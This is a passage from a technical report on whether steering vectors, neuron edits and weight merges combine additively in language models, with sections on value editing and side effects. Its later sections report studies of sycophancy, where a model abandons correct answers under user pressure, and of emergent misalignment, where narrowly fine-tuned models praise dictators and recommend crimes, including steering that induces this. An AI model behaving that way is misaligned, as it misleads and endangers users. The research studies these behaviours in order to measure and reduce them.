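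The third row applies to giving a model several new dispositions, and only 29% of pairs in that row kept both. However, a trait can count as "lost" and still be fairly strong, since two traits that each score 95 alone and 70 together have both fallen by more than 20 points. Some pairs, such as humorous and somber, are also hard to combine in any text.

These categories also don't measure interaction. For example, if a model scores 85 for agreeableness, the agreeableness vector alone raises this to 90, and the impoliteness vector alone lowers it by 40, then the additive prediction for both vectors is 85 + 5 − 40 = 50. If the model scores exactly 50 with both vectors, the interaction is zero, but the study would count agreeableness as lost. The study therefore shows how often two traits can coexist at full strength, which matters in practice, but it doesn't show whether their effects add.

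Zeng and colleagues did not test random vectors of the same length. Some pairs may have collapsed because the combined vector was too large for the model, regardless of which traits were combined.

### Results for and against simple addition

The best evidence for additivity comes from Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*. They computed ten vectors for Qwen2.5-7B, one for each end of the Big Five personality dimensions, and added the inventive and nervous vectors at a strength of 1. They also scored carelessness, which neither vector was meant to change:

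| Vectors added | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both (additive prediction) | 88.2 | 45.4 | 11.2 |
| Both (measured) | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |

The prediction is within 0.6 points for all three traits, including the side effect on carelessness.

In another experiment, the team kept the outgoing vector at a strength of 1 and varied the compassionate vector from −1 to 2. Extraversion changed by about one point at most, and the team concluded that the two vectors are causally independent. But their compassion scores suggest a large interaction. Without the outgoing vector, subtracting the compassionate vector lowered the compassion score from 90.8 to 71.8, a loss of 19 points. With the outgoing vector, the same subtraction lowered the score from 91.0 to only 85.3, a loss of 5.7.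 The outgoing vector hardly affected compassion by itself, yet it prevented most of the loss, so a test of whether one vector changes the other's trait can miss an interaction between the two. The exact size of this interaction is uncertain because the figures come from separate runs.

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, had much less success with writing styles such as similes, rhetorical questions and a formal tone. They first tuned each vector alone, choosing the layer and strength that gave the most trait expression while keeping an average coherence score of at least 75 out of 100. They then compared several ways of combining two vectors. One was to add both at full strength after removing from the second vector the part that points along the first:

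v₂ − (v₂ · u₁)u₁,

where u₁ is the first vector scaled to a length of 1. Another was to add each vector at its own layer. They also tried the average of the two tuned vectors, and an average in which both vectors have the same length:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: change in expression | Qwen2.5-7B: coherence | Llama-3.1-8B: change in expression | Llama-3.1-8B: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared direction removed | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
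| Separate layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average of tuned vectors | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Equal-length average, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Equal-length average, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method lost at least 15 points of expression compared with steering for one trait. In a test of writing emails and summaries with up to four vectors combined, expression fell with each added vector, and with four vectors most methods produced no overall expression of the styles.

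Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, tried to make Llama-3-8B more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable at the same time. Their vectors came from a classifier that learned to separate activations on texts with high and low levels of each trait. What they call naive steering adds these independently trained vectors one after another at successive layers. It barely changed the traits, which they scored from 1 to 5, but it raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 9.95 to 27.16:

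| | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Independently trained vectors | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Vectors trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

For the last row, the team trained each new vector partly on activations that the earlier vectors had already shifted by random amounts. In quantitative genetics terms, they fitted each vector's effect over a range of backgrounds instead of one. The resulting vectors moved the three traits about 4.5 times as far in total as the independent ones did, and raised perplexity much less.

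### Dose, angle, layer or scoring

Steering strength is the most likely reason why the results for personality and writing style differ so much. Feng and colleagues and Subbiah and colleagues both steered Qwen2.5-7B at or near layer 20, with vectors computed in the same way. But Feng and colleagues tested their inventive and nervous vectors at half the highest strength they used. Subbiah and colleagues had tuned each vector to express its style as strongly as possible while the model stayed coherent, so adding a second vector at full strength often risks making the output incoherent.

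This problem gets worse as traits are added. If n vectors each have length d and are at right angles to one another, their sum has length d√n. If a model becomes incoherent when the total push exceeds a length R, each vector can have a length of at most R/√n, which is 71% of R with two traits, 50% with four and 25% with sixteen.

Averaging weakens the vectors even more, because each gets only 1/n of its strength, or 25% with four traits. The total push shrank as Subbiah and colleagues added traits, which explains why outputs steered with the equal-length averages became more coherent but expressed each style less. Part of the decline in expression at four traits is thus due to dilution rather than interaction, so Subbiah and colleagues suggest raising the overall strength as the number of traits grows.

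Lowering a vector's strength weakens its effect more for some traits than for others. In Feng and colleagues' data, halving the strength of the nervous vector from 2 to 1 reduces its effect from 83.8 points to 32.6. Halving the careless vector reduces its effect only from 93.4 to 81.0, because its score is already close to the ceiling.

Dose doesn't explain everything, however. Hoppe and colleagues found that at any given perplexity, the vectors they had trained in sequence produced higher personality scores than the independent ones. Turning the independent vectors down would have made the model more coherent, but they would still have been less effective than the sequential ones. It matters that each independent vector came from an unsteered model but was used in one that other vectors had already changed.

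#### The angle between vectors

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026) prove a theorem about how this cosine limits what adding the vectors can do. They assume that a trait's score depends linearly on how far the activation moves in that trait's direction, with an error that grows no faster than the square of the total movement.

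If both vectors have length 1 and their cosine similarity is c, adding the first at strength 1 and the second at strength λ moves the activation by 1 + λc in the first direction and λ + c in the second. When c is zero or positive, any λ of at least 1 − c pushes both traits with at least strength 1, apart from small errors. When c is negative, a positive λ weakens the first trait, and a negative λ pushes against the second. According to the theorem, no value of λ can then make the model express both traits well.

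This result depends on keeping the first vector at a fixed strength. If one raises both strengths to s, each trait gets a push of s(1 + c), so s = 1/(1 + c) restores a full push for both. The sum then has length

√(2/(1 + c)).

That is 1.15 for a cosine of 0.5, 1.41 for orthogonal vectors, 2 for a cosine of −0.5 and 2.6 for −0.7. Opposed vectors need a larger total dose, which moves the model closer to where the linear assumption fails, though a slightly negative cosine raises the dose very little.

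Personality vectors can be far from orthogonal. Feng and colleagues call theirs approximately orthogonal, but report a cosine of 0.75 between the vectors for calm and dependable, and −0.71 between those for calm and careless. The inventive and nervous vectors, whose effects added so well, were among the more nearly orthogonal pairs. But Subbiah and colleagues gained little by making their vectors orthogonal. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the direction that two vectors shared worked no better than adding the vectors at separate layers. The test was imperfect because they could remove the shared direction only from pairs tuned to the same layer.

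Two vectors can also interact in later layers even if they are orthogonal. Vectors u and v are orthogonal if the products of their coordinates sum to zero (uᵀv = 0). Their interaction is uᵀH̄v, by the formula in the section on why neuron effects add, so it also depends on how the score curves. For example, if the score is the product of two coordinates, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal but have an interaction of 1.

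Normalisation adds a smaller interaction. If steering vectors are each half as long as the stream and at right angles to it and to one another, a single vector contributes 0.447 of the stream's length after normalisation. Each contributes 0.408 when two are added, and 0.354 when four are added. Steering four traits at once would therefore reduce each vector's contribution by about a fifth compared with steering one alone, even though the vectors do not overlap.

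Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) tested two nearly orthogonal vectors in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, one that made the model answer in another language and one that made its answers shorter. They used four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters and added each vector at the layer where it worked best. The combination generally did worse on average than asking for a short answer in that language, and its success varied widely between languages. They attribute this to a slight positive cosine between the vectors in late layers. But they added the language vector at an early layer and the conciseness vector near the middle, so a small overlap in late layers is not a convincing explanation.

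#### Layers and scoring

The choice of layer explains little of the difference between the studies. Zeng and colleagues and Feng and colleagues both steered at layer 20 and got very different results, although in different models. Subbiah and colleagues and Hoppe and colleagues spread vectors over several layers and still saw interference. Spreading them may even make the background problem worse, because the layers in between process the first change before the second vector is added.

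Some of the apparent interaction comes from how the outputs were scored. Kang and colleagues combined scores for language, brevity and relevance using the harmonic mean, which is low if any one score is low. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an ordinary mean of 0.7 but a harmonic mean of 0.54. They also measured brevity in tokens, and some languages need more tokens to say the same thing, so switching language can lower the brevity score even if the two vectors don't interact inside the model. Hoppe and colleagues scored the model's one-sentence descriptions of itself, not its behaviour.

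To find out whether two vectors interact, an engineer should therefore test each one alone and both together at several strengths, scoring every trait and the model's coherence each time. If the interaction disappears at low strengths, weaker steering may solve the problem. If it remains, the engineer needs to recompute one vector with the other applied.

### Choosing neurons jointly

Likewise, ranking individual neurons by their separate effects and changing the top few can give a poor combination. Suppose changing neuron A adds 3 points to a score, changing B adds 2.5 and changing C adds 1.5. If A and B have an interaction of −2 and A and C have none, changing A and B together adds only 3.5 points, while changing A and C adds 4.5, even though B has a larger effect than C on its own.

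In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) developed a method for choosing neurons together. Their neurons are individual numbers in the outputs of attention heads, not the MLP neurons discussed in most of this report, but the problem is the same. They want a model to perform a task, such as translating a word into French, without being given any examples.

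They begin by comparing each neuron's average activation on prompts with ten worked examples and on prompts with none. Call the difference a′. They then estimate the effect of changing one neuron by this amount:

estimated effect = a′ × slope of the right answer's logit with respect to the neuron.

The team starts its search from the n neurons with the largest estimates. It changes each neuron i by sᵢa′ᵢ and looks for the strengths sᵢ that make the right answers most probable, with at most n nonzero strengths. After each step, it recalculates the slopes with the current changes in place, so a neuron can drop out because another has made it redundant, or enter because another has made it useful. Changing the initial n neurons without this search would be an additive edit. The search runs for up to 50 steps. Because it can get stuck on a set that no small change improves, the team repeats it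 from several different starting sets.

A test on Llama-3.2-3B showed that the first draft is not enough, because the estimated effects were wrong for some single neurons as well as for combinations. Some neurons sampled from the 16 with the largest estimated effects on translation lowered the logit of the right word when changed alone. Pairs of neurons in different layers also interacted, and the best strength could differ between the two neurons in a pair.

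Across 12 tasks and three models, changing 1 to 64 neurons (less than 0.1% of those available) was usually enough to make the model perform the task. This worked better than adding a vector that changes the whole residual stream, and often as well as giving the model ten examples. When few neurons were changed, sets spread over several layers did clearly better than sets from one layer.

Most of these tasks had one correct answer, which gave the search a precise target. The team also tested the method on several hundred concepts in open-ended writing, where it needed more neurons and did about as well as other recent methods. For a value such as honesty, the search would need a score that rises only when the model becomes more honest, because it would favor any change that raises the score. The strengths are also chosen for one particular combination of neurons, so someone who later adds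 a second set for another value would have to test both sets together or repeat the search.

### Adding weight changes

A task vector, as described at the start of the report, is a model's weights after some extra training minus its weights before. If τ₁ and τ₂ are two task vectors and θ stands for the original weights, adding them gives

new weights = θ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂,

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strengths. Ilharco and colleagues introduced this method, task arithmetic, in 2022. They found that an image model with two task vectors was nearly as accurate on both tasks as two separately trained models. They could also subtract a task vector: training GPT-2 on toxic comments and subtracting the resulting change reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%.

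It is surprising that this works, because weights in different layers multiply one another. Take a network with two layers and one weight in each, so that its output is w₂w₁x. If both weights and the input are 1, raising either weight by 0.5 raises the output by 0.5, but raising both raises it by 1.25. The interaction is 0.25, although the network has no non-linear functions at all. By contrast, two changes to the same weight matrix always add in that layer's output, because

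(W + D₁ + D₂)x = Wx + D₁x + D₂x.

In 2023, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues explained the success of task arithmetic by what they called weight disentanglement. A model has this property if each task vector affects only the inputs of its own task. For any input x that belongs to the first task,

output(x; θ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂) = output(x; θ + λ₁τ₁),

so the second vector makes no difference. They considered a simpler explanation, that the weight changes are small enough for the output to depend on them linearly. But replacing trained models with their linear approximations made them less accurate, so linearity alone could not account for the results. Training the linear approximation itself did make the task vectors easier to combine.

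This explanation gives less reason to expect changes to combine without interference for values than for tasks. Pictures of road signs and handwritten digits are separate sets of inputs, so the change for each task can affect only its own inputs. But honesty and kindness often apply to the same prompt, for example when a user asks what the model thinks of a bad poem. Both changes then have to combine in one response, so disentanglement by input can't help.

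#### Merging more than two changes

Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, tested merging on behaviours that apply to the same response: its language, length, capitalisation and number of sentences. For each behaviour, they trained an adapter (a compact set of weight changes) for Qwen3-8B. They then merged the adapters with DARE, which reduces interference by deleting a random share of each adapter's changes and scaling up the rest. A response succeeded only if it showed every requested behaviour.

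Success should fall as constraints are added, even without interference. If the model satisfies each constraint independently with probability p, it satisfies two with probability p² and three with probability p³. One can therefore estimate p from the results for two constraints and predict the results for three:

| Method and set of behaviours | Two constraints | Three constraints, predicted | Three constraints, measured |
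|---|---|---|---|
| Merged adapters, main set | 81.5% | 73.6% | 58.4% |
| Instructions, main set | 90.7% | 86.4% | 83.7% |
| Merged adapters, with held-out behaviours | 44.8% | 30.0% | 17.6% |
| Instructions, with held-out behaviours | 71.8% | 60.8% | 54.0% |

The merged adapters fall short of the prediction by 15 points on the main set, compared with 3 points for written instructions. The lower rows include four behaviours that the team held out to test another method. Some of these combinations are inherently difficult, such as title case in German, which already capitalises all nouns. The prediction is rough because the groups of three may contain harder behaviours than the pairs, but the smaller shortfall for instructions suggests that merging itself causes interference.

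In the same test, steering vectors satisfied both constraints in fewer than 2% of cases. This is weak evidence about how well they combine, because they are also poor at enforcing single constraints of this kind.

The team's own method represents each behaviour by a trained token in the prompt, and adds one more token for combining them. Without the combining token, the model satisfied 62.1% of the harder pairs and 33.2% of the harder triples. With it, the figures rose to 76.9% and 59.5%, although the team had trained the combining token only on pairs. The tokens for the separate behaviours stayed the same, so the improvement came entirely from learning how to combine them. The combining token acts like an interaction term in a formula.

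Other researchers reduce interference within the weights. In 2025, Gargiulo and colleagues compressed the weight changes for each task to a tenth of their size and kept 99% of the accuracy. Each change therefore depends on relatively few directions in each weight matrix, and tasks interfere where these directions overlap. Removing the overlap made merging the changes work better. This prevents interference only in the weights themselves, and later layers can still combine the results in non-linear ways, as they can with steering vectors.

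#### Weight steering

In 2025, Fierro and Roger applied the idea behind steering vectors to weights. They trained one copy of a model to show a behaviour, such as sycophancy, and another copy to show its opposite. Let θ⁺ and θ⁻ be the weights of the two copies. The edited model is

new weights = θ + k(θ⁺ − θ⁻),

where k sets the strength and can be negative. Changes that both copies have in common cancel out, such as those from learning the format of the training data. An ordinary task vector would include them. In their experiments, weight steering often changed behaviour more widely than activation steering did before it damaged the model's general abilities.

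This is probably the closest existing method to editing a value by adding a weight change, but the main experiments dealt with one behaviour at a time. It is still unknown whether the effects of ten such changes would add, and the merged adapters are a reason to doubt it.

#### Many edits in succession

Engineers can also edit a model repeatedly, computing each change after making the last. Unlike precomputed changes, each edit then takes account of the model's current state, but it can still undo earlier ones. Most of the evidence comes from editing facts, such as who holds an office. In 2024, Gupta and colleagues used two common methods, ROME and MEMIT, to edit one fact after another. The models gradually lost earlier edits and got worse at other tasks, then suddenly collapsed.

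In a further study in 2025, Gupta and colleagues traced much of the damage to the growing size of the edited weight matrix. The growth is fastest when edits point the same way. A thousand edits of size 1 then add up to 1,000, compared with about 32 if their directions are unrelated. A layer with much larger weights adds much larger outputs to the residual stream, and these outweigh the contributions of other layers. By limiting this growth and stopping each edit early, the team made 10,000 edits in a row while maintaining the model's performance on other tasks.

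AlphaEdit, another method from 2025, protects existing knowledge more directly. Let K be a matrix whose columns are the layer's inputs for facts that should stay the same. The method allows only changes D for which DK = 0, and therefore

(W + D)K = WK.

The layer's output for the protected facts then stays the same however many edits one makes. This suits facts, because questions about different countries' capitals rarely need the same answer. Values are harder to edit this way, because making a model more honest should change its responses to a wide range of ordinary prompts, and protecting more of those prompts' inputs leaves less room for the edit.

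## Editing values through neurons, and the effects on other values

Researchers can make a language model favour a chosen value in many more of its answers by changing the activations of selected neurons, but this usually strengthens other values too. The two main studies measured how much such edits shift the chosen value, and one also measured the effects on other values. Neither tested whether the effects of the edited neurons are additive.

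### Schwartz's ten values

Both studies use a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who identified ten basic values that people in all cultures recognise. Nine of them fall into four groups:

| Group | Values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Conservation |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Self-transcendence |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |
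| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (care for people close to us), universalism (concern for everyone and for nature) | Self-enhancement |

The tenth, hedonism, belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement.

Schwartz arranged the values in a circle. Neighbouring values have similar motives. For example, achievement and power both involve social standing. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict, so someone who pursues power will often have to neglect benevolence. If a model's values are organised like people's, strengthening one value should also strengthen its neighbours and weaken its opposites.

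### ValueLocate: neurons that respond to opposite values

In *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a method they call ValueLocate to look for neurons that behave differently when a model plays people with opposite values. They had GPT-4o write 15,000 questions about everyday dilemmas and 640 short character descriptions. Half the descriptions expressed one of the four groups of values, and half expressed its opposite. The model being studied then answered the questions in character.

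For each neuron, the team added up its activations over the text and recorded whether the total was positive. Let δ be the share of prompts with a positive total when the model plays someone who holds the value, minus the share when it plays someone who holds the opposite value. If a neuron's total is positive on 60% of the first kind of prompt and 50% of the second, δ is 0.10. A neuron counts as supporting the value if δ is at least 0.03, and as opposing it if δ is at most −0.03. In Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than 0.4% of neurons met either threshold, and most of these were near the middle of the model.

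To strengthen the value, the team changed each activation m as follows:

supporting neuron: m × (1 + γδ),

opposing neuron: the smaller of m and 0,

where γ sets the strength. With γ = 2, which they used in most tests, a supporting neuron with δ = 0.10 becomes 1.2 times as active. An opposing neuron with a positive activation is switched off entirely. Much of the effect may therefore come from switching off opposing neurons, but the reported scores combine both steps.

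Another model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how strongly they expressed the value. In Llama-3.1-8B, strengthening openness to change gave a score of 4.7, and reversing the edit gave 2.2. For self-enhancement, the scores were 4.1 and 1.2. Editing the same number of random neurons made little difference. Su and colleagues scored only the group of values they were editing, so their results don't show whether the edits also affected the other three groups.

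### NeVA: neurons that write in a value's direction

In *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose neurons by what each one adds to the residual stream. Their method, NeVA, starts with a probe for each value, a simple classifier that predicts from the residual stream whether a text expresses that value. The probe's weights form a direction W. The team trained each probe on pairs of contrasting texts and kept only those that were more than 95% accurate on held-out texts.

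The cosine between W and a neuron's output vector v,

s = cos(v, W),

is positive if the neuron pushes the stream towards the value when its activation is positive, and negative if it pushes away. In Llama-3-8B, the team usually edited the 3% of neurons with the largest cosines, positive or negative, in each of 16 middle layers. Each layer has 14,336 neurons, so one edit changes about 6,900.

The editing rule is

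new activation = m × (1 + sign(m) × sign(s) × β),

where β is the strength and sign() is 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. With β = 0.9, the rule has these effects:

| | Activation of 2 becomes | Activation of −2 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron that supports the value (s > 0) | 3.8 | −0.2 |
| Neuron that opposes the value (s < 0) | 0.2 | −3.8 |

A supporting neuron's activation always rises and an opposing neuron's always falls. The rule is equivalent to

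new activation = m + sign(s) × β × |m|,

so a neuron that is inactive on a prompt stays inactive, and a very active one changes a lot. The edit to one neuron moves the stream along W by β × |m| × |s| × (length of v), which is never negative. Every edited neuron therefore pushes the stream towards the value. By the argument in the section on why neuron effects add, interactions between such neurons are likely to share a sign and accumulate.

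Yang and colleagues tested NeVA on 100 dilemmas for each value. For achievement, one question asks whether Hannah should work towards becoming a partner at her firm or change to a career that excites her. A judge model counts an answer as a success if it favours the option that matches the value, and as a failure if it weighs both sides. Llama-3-8B favoured achievement in 6% of answers without editing, 28% with a steering method called ConVA, and 52% with NeVA. NeVA had the highest success rate for all ten values. It lowered the model's average score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, only slightly, from 65.7% to 64.1%.

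### Indirect evidence on whether the effects add

Neither study compared the effect of editing a group of neurons with the sum of their separate effects. Su and colleagues found that scores rose steadily as they increased the number of edited neurons from 10 to 50, but they didn't measure the effect of each neuron separately. Yang and colleagues designed NeVA for one value at a time and warn that for several values, "simple superposition of neuron edits may lead to unstable interactions".

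Their figures for achievement give some indirect evidence. With β fixed at 0.9, they varied the share of neurons edited:

| Neurons edited | Answers that favour achievement | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | – |
| 1% | 33% | 2.04 |
| 2% | 47% | 2.63 |
| 3% | 52% | 2.83 |
| 4% | 63% | 3.28 |
| 5% | 64% | 3.33 |

In log-odds, where the 100% ceiling should matter less, the first 1% of neurons adds 2.04 and the next 4% adds only 1.29. Negative interactions between neurons could cause the smaller gain, but the later neurons probably also have weaker individual effects, because the first ones are the best aligned with the value.

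Changing the strength, β, avoids this problem because the neurons stay the same. With 3% of neurons edited, raising β from 0.5 to 1 raises the success rate from 26% to 61%. The gain in log-odds nearly doubles, from 1.71 to 3.20, as expected if the effects were additive. But with only 100 questions, the uncertainty is large enough to hide considerable interactions in either direction. These gains are also calculated from the average success rate over all questions, so they can differ from the average effect on each question.

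### Value leakage

Yang and colleagues use the term value leakage for an unintended increase in one value when someone edits another. If an edit aimed at value i raises the success rate for value j, the leakage is the size of the increase. If the success rate for j falls or stays the same, the leakage is zero. They then divide by the gain that the same method achieves when it aims at j directly:

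leakage ratio = max(change in j when editing i, 0) / (gain in j when editing j).

If an edit for achievement raises the success rate for power by 10 points, and an edit for power raises it by 40, the leakage ratio is 0.25. A ratio of 1 would mean that the edit for achievement raises the success rate for power as much as the edit for power does.

The ratio averaged 0.67 for ConVA and 0.40 for NeVA over all 90 pairs of values in Llama-3-8B. Many pairs had ratios of 1 or more with ConVA, and often the two values were not close in Schwartz's circle. Most of the leakage that remained with NeVA was between values in the same group.

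Yang and colleagues conclude that editing neurons reduces leakage by about 40%, but they measure leakage as the ratio of side effects to intended effects, which can fall without any change in the side effects. NeVA raises achievement by 46 points when achievement is the target, and ConVA raises it by only 22. If edits for other values raised achievement by 10 points under both methods, the ratio would be 0.22 for NeVA and 0.45 for ConVA. ConVA also barely moves some values, such as power and conformity, and dividing by such small gains makes the ratio very large. NeVA seems to have smaller side effects relative to its intended effects, which is useful because one could weaken its edits and still match ConVA's gains. However, the averages alone don't show that its side effects are smaller in absolute terms.

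The measure also ignores decreases. If an edit for achievement raised power by 10 points and lowered benevolence by 30, only the 10 points would count as leakage. Schwartz's theory predicts decreases of this kind, and they may be the most important side effects for an engineer. The measure also counts some random variation as leakage, because chance decreases don't cancel chance increases.

Some of the leakage may not involve values. In all four example questions that Yang and colleagues give, answering yes matches the value, as in "Should David help his friend move?" An edit that made the model more inclined to say yes, or less inclined to list pros and cons, would therefore raise the success rate for all ten values. Researchers could check this by swapping the options so that answering yes conflicts with the value.

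The remaining leakage stays within Schwartz's groups of related values. This suggests that the edits affect something meaningful, since random damage would not follow those groups. But values in the same group can differ greatly in how desirable they are. Someone who wants a model to give more weight to achievement may strongly object if the edit also makes it give more weight to power.

### Additivity and independence are separate properties

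Leakage is a form of pleiotropy, and pleiotropy is compatible with perfect additivity. Suppose that editing two neurons, A and B, changes two scores as follows, with no interactions:

| Edit | Honesty | Kindness |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −2 |
| B | +2 | +1 |
| A and B | +5 | −1 |
| A, and B at double strength | +7 | 0 |

Each neuron affects both traits, even though the neurons' effects on each trait add exactly. Similarly, in Feng and colleagues' experiment, the personality vectors for inventiveness and nervousness had side effects on carelessness that added almost perfectly.

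Two neurons can also interact in their effect on one value without affecting others. For example, two redundant neurons may affect only honesty. Editing them leaves other values unchanged, but editing both changes honesty by a different amount than the sum of the changes from editing each one alone.

Additivity makes side effects easier to correct. In the last row of the table, B's effect on kindness cancels A's, and an engineer could have calculated the right strengths in advance. With more neurons, an engineer can cancel side effects on more traits by solving a set of linear equations, one for each trait. But this only works for traits that someone has measured, and only if the neurons affect the traits in different proportions. If B instead changed honesty by +6 and kindness by −4, its effects would be in the same ratio as A's. Every combination that raised honesty by 3 points would then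 lower kindness by 2, and adding more neurons with the same ratio wouldn't help. Breeders face the same difficulty when the variants that increase growth also harm health.

### Twenty neurons for sycophancy

Side effects can occur even within what looks like a single value. Liu and colleagues studied sycophancy in Qwen3.5-2B, which has about 147,000 MLP neurons. The model answered a factual question correctly, then the user objected ("Are you sure?") and suggested a wrong answer. The model gave in on 11 of 30 questions. Ablating 20 neurons reduced this to zero. For example, when the user challenged its correct answer that humans have 46 chromosomes, the original model apologised and changed the answer to 48. The edited model said it was sure and kept its answer of 46.

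By this test alone, the edit made the model more honest under pressure. But the same neurons also help the model correct other people's mistakes. On 200 questions that contain a false claim, ablating ten of the neurons reduced the model's correction rate from 51.5% to zero. Asked to confirm that the capital of France is London, the edited model began by agreeing, then correctly explained that London is the capital of the United Kingdom and Paris the capital of France.

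Liu and colleagues suggest that the neurons make the model second-guess. This would lead it to correct a user who begins with a false claim, but also to give in when a user disputes a right answer it has already given. If so, the neurons have a single function, and whether it is good or bad depends on the conversation.

Doubling the activations of ten of these neurons raised the single-turn correction rate from 52% to 88%. In the larger Qwen3-4B, doubling the activations of ten neurons raised it from 49% to 63%. If the explanation is right, the same change should make the models give in more often when a user disputes a correct answer. An engineer should therefore test both situations before choosing either edit.

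The sycophancy neurons also appear to interact. On 16 questions with false claims, ablating one neuron stopped the model from correcting 1 claim and ablating another stopped it from correcting 2, but ablating both stopped it from correcting 5. That is 2 more than the sum of the separate effects, an interaction two thirds the size of that sum. But as explained earlier, a yes/no measure can show an interaction even if the effects on the log-odds are additive.

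### Emergent misalignment

Pleiotropy is strongest when narrow training changes a model's behaviour on almost every topic. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, and 6% on a set of 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance. When the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so it apparently depends on the intent that the examples imply.

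Training on other kinds of data has similar effects. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) mentions an experiment in which training on maths problems with invalid solutions made a model more inclined to evil. Bad medical advice also has this effect, and so do examples of unpopular taste, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

#### The case for a shared direction

One explanation is that the model already has a direction in its residual stream for something like a harmful persona. Training on insecure code moves the activations along this direction. The model uses the direction on every topic, so its behaviour changes on every topic. In terms of the example with honesty and kindness, the different kinds of bad training data would all have nearly the same profile of effects.

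Soligo and colleagues supported this account in 2025 by comparing models trained on different harmful datasets. For each model, they calculated the average difference in activations between misaligned and aligned answers. The resulting directions were very similar, with cosines mostly above 0.8.

Interventions provide stronger evidence than similarity. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find features that harmful training strengthens, including ones related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering a normal model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. Steering could also return misaligned models almost to normal.

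Nadaf looked for the persona in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training. He ran the model on the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Since the answer was identical, the difference in activations came only from the description of the speaker. The four main directions of this difference overlapped strongly across four unrelated topics.

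He then removed the persona directions from the residual stream throughout harmful training, and the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. But removing them during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show that one can prevent the side effects of training while keeping its intended effect.

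Nadaf also found that a fixed amount of bad data spread over four subjects caused more broad misalignment than he could explain by adding up the weight changes from training on each subject separately. The effects of different bad datasets thus seem to interact by reinforcing one another, at least in this model.

#### The case against a single direction

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the shared direction depends on the format of the data. They compared the directions from models trained on different datasets:

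| Model | Datasets compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

The datasets that gave similar directions all consisted of ordinary questions and answers. Rewriting the same tastes as small computer programs eliminated the similarity. Li and colleagues also took the direction from the model trained on insecure code and removed it from the model trained on medical advice. This increased misalignment, whereas removing the medical-advice model's own direction reduced it.

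They also found that misalignment spreads unevenly. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, models gave more evil answers to prompts that were more similar to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance from that data and how evil the answers were. This figure overstates the correlation for single prompts, because the team averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the best layer. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found the effect uneven, and found that a model's activations before the training predict which questions it will affect.

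*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the phenomenon is considerably more brittle than earlier work implied, and found no stable internal sign of it. In Nadaf's own training runs, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. This reverses Betley and colleagues' result, although Nadaf's internal measurements distinguished the two datasets in the expected direction.

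The evidence fits several broad directions better than a single universal one. Advice-like datasets seem to share one direction, and code seems to use another. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points to a similar partial overlap. Three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-3B used some of the same attention heads, and the heads' activations could partly replace one another across versions. Each direction affects many dispositions at once, so an engineer has to expect side effects whether there is one direction or several. But if there are several, a vector that removes misalignment from one model can make it worse in another.

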